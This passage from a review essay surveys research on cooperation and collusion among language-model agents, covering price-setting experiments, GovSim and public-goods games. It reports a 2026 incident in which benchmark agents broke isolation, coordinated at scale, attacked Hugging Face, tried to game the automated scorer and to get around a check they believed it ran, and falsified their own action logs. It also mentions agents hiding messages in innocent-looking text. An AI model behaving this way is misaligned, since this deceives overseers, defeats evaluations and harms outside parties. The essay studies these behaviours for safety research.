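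Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have already adopted generative AI for pricing, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Unlike the agents in this experiment, agents in real markets might also be able to talk to each other. Agents can also divide a market without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell ended up splitting the market between them. Models could also hide messages in innocent-looking text, which would make an agreement harder to detect.

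### Predicting others and exploiting them

GPT-4's pricing depended on what it expected its rival to do. Fish and colleagues found that agents with the more collusive instructions expressed more concern about starting a price war in their notes to themselves. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". The agent then set substantially higher prices than it would have otherwise. Predicting a rival's response therefore made customers worse off, although the researchers supplied the prediction.

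In GovSim, accuracy at similar predictions went along with better results for everyone. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems in which it had to work out how much it could safely take, based on its beliefs about what others would do. Accuracy on this test explained 82% of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted. This doesn't show that theory of mind in particular matters, because three tests that did not require beliefs about others explained between 69% and 92%. Models that did well on one test generally did well on all of them.

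Neither experiment varied a model's theory of mind while keeping its other abilities the same, and neither was about lying. In de Weerd and colleagues' simulations, agents that reasoned about their partners made better offers in negotiations, but the agents were simple programs. So it is uncertain whether better theory of mind would make language models deceive or exploit others more in a negotiation. The clearest case of models trying to deceive someone based on a guess about what that party could see was a real incident.

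### Hundreds of agents with the same unwanted goal

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

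Errors in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and those agents all wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. One agent's pass did not prevent another's, so they had almost the same goal and no reason to mislead each other. Their cooperation was a failure only for OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

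The agents coordinated without being told to, on a scale that no experiment in this area has matched. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message. One that arrived later began organising the others, reasoning that it should find a way to delegate instead of trying to "own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this organiser. The group also developed conventions for managing shared work, such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP".

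Some agents helped the others in ways that an agent that cared only about its own score would not have. They took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to learn something useful to the others. They also warned newcomers away from information they thought would hurt the newcomers' chances of passing. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. Unlike the original CooperBench pairs, these agents could all consult a shared written record, which also helped GPT-5.5's teams in the rerun.

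They did not coordinate perfectly, and the organiser complained of "too many duplicate efforts". More seriously, their plans depended on a false belief, which good communication spread to everyone who joined. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer was checking for. But they thought it would also read the record of each agent's actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents spent days trying to get around it, and some looked for ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined.

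It is hard to say how much of this was due to capability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a highly capable internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one that it describes as highly persistent, so persistence may have mattered as well as capability. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched, although agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help.

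In explaining the behaviour, OpenAI emphasizes training. CyberScoop's news article *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months earlier and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security. The plan in OpenAI's technical report includes changes to how it trains models and tests their alignment. The report also claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

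METR's account also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not have all the communications of the agents they were investigating, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

### What explains the differences between models?

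The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions, because researchers can change them while keeping the model the same. One sentence moved GPT-4's profits from about halfway between competition and monopoly to nearly the maximum, and another made GovSim's resources last four months longer. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, larger models told to be altruistic survived longer in harsh conditions than the same models told to be selfish.

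Training probably matters a lot too. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking both reasoned at length about the same public-goods game, but one contributed 2% of the time and the other 93%. It is hard to attribute so large a gap to a difference in intelligence. Their developers trained them differently, although Li and Shirado's results cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

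Incentives had less effect than one might expect in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which studied a collective-risk game played by groups made up of two different models. In these games, players pay into a fund, and if the fund misses its target, they face a known risk of losing whatever they kept. Suppose a player has 40 and must pay 20 for the group to reach the target. If it pays, it keeps 20. If it pays nothing, the group misses the target, and the player keeps an average of 36 when the risk of loss is 10%, but only 4 when the risk is 90%. A selfish player should therefore be much more willing to pay when the risk is high.

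The models hardly responded to the level of risk. Groups that combined GPT-5.6 Luna with Qwen3-235B scored 10, 8 and 12 out of 100 at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, while groups that combined Luna with Grok 4.20 scored 98, 92 and 94. Luna's groups with Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more clearly, with their score rising from 66 to 82. But which model Luna played with mattered far more than the risk, since its groups averaged 10 with Qwen and 95 with Grok.

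Results like these support the advice in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) to specify the conditions of each test instead of treating cooperation as a fixed property of a model. DeepSeek-V3, for example, contributed only 23% of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round game, but gave an average of 14.3 tokens out of 20 in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, where agents could reward each other.

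The evidence therefore supports Hammond and colleagues' warning that progress may make conflict and collusion worse, but it doesn't show that progress generally does. Agents need some capability to coordinate at all, because a model must be able to find a profitable price before it can keep prices high, and to calculate a safe catch before it can agree on one. Above that level, capability seems mainly to help agents pursue whatever goal their training and instructions have given them. To measure its effect separately, researchers would have to change how well a model reasons while keeping its training and instructions the same. In the closest attempts so far, extra reasoning made GPT-4o contribute much less to the common fund but made o3-mini contribute more.
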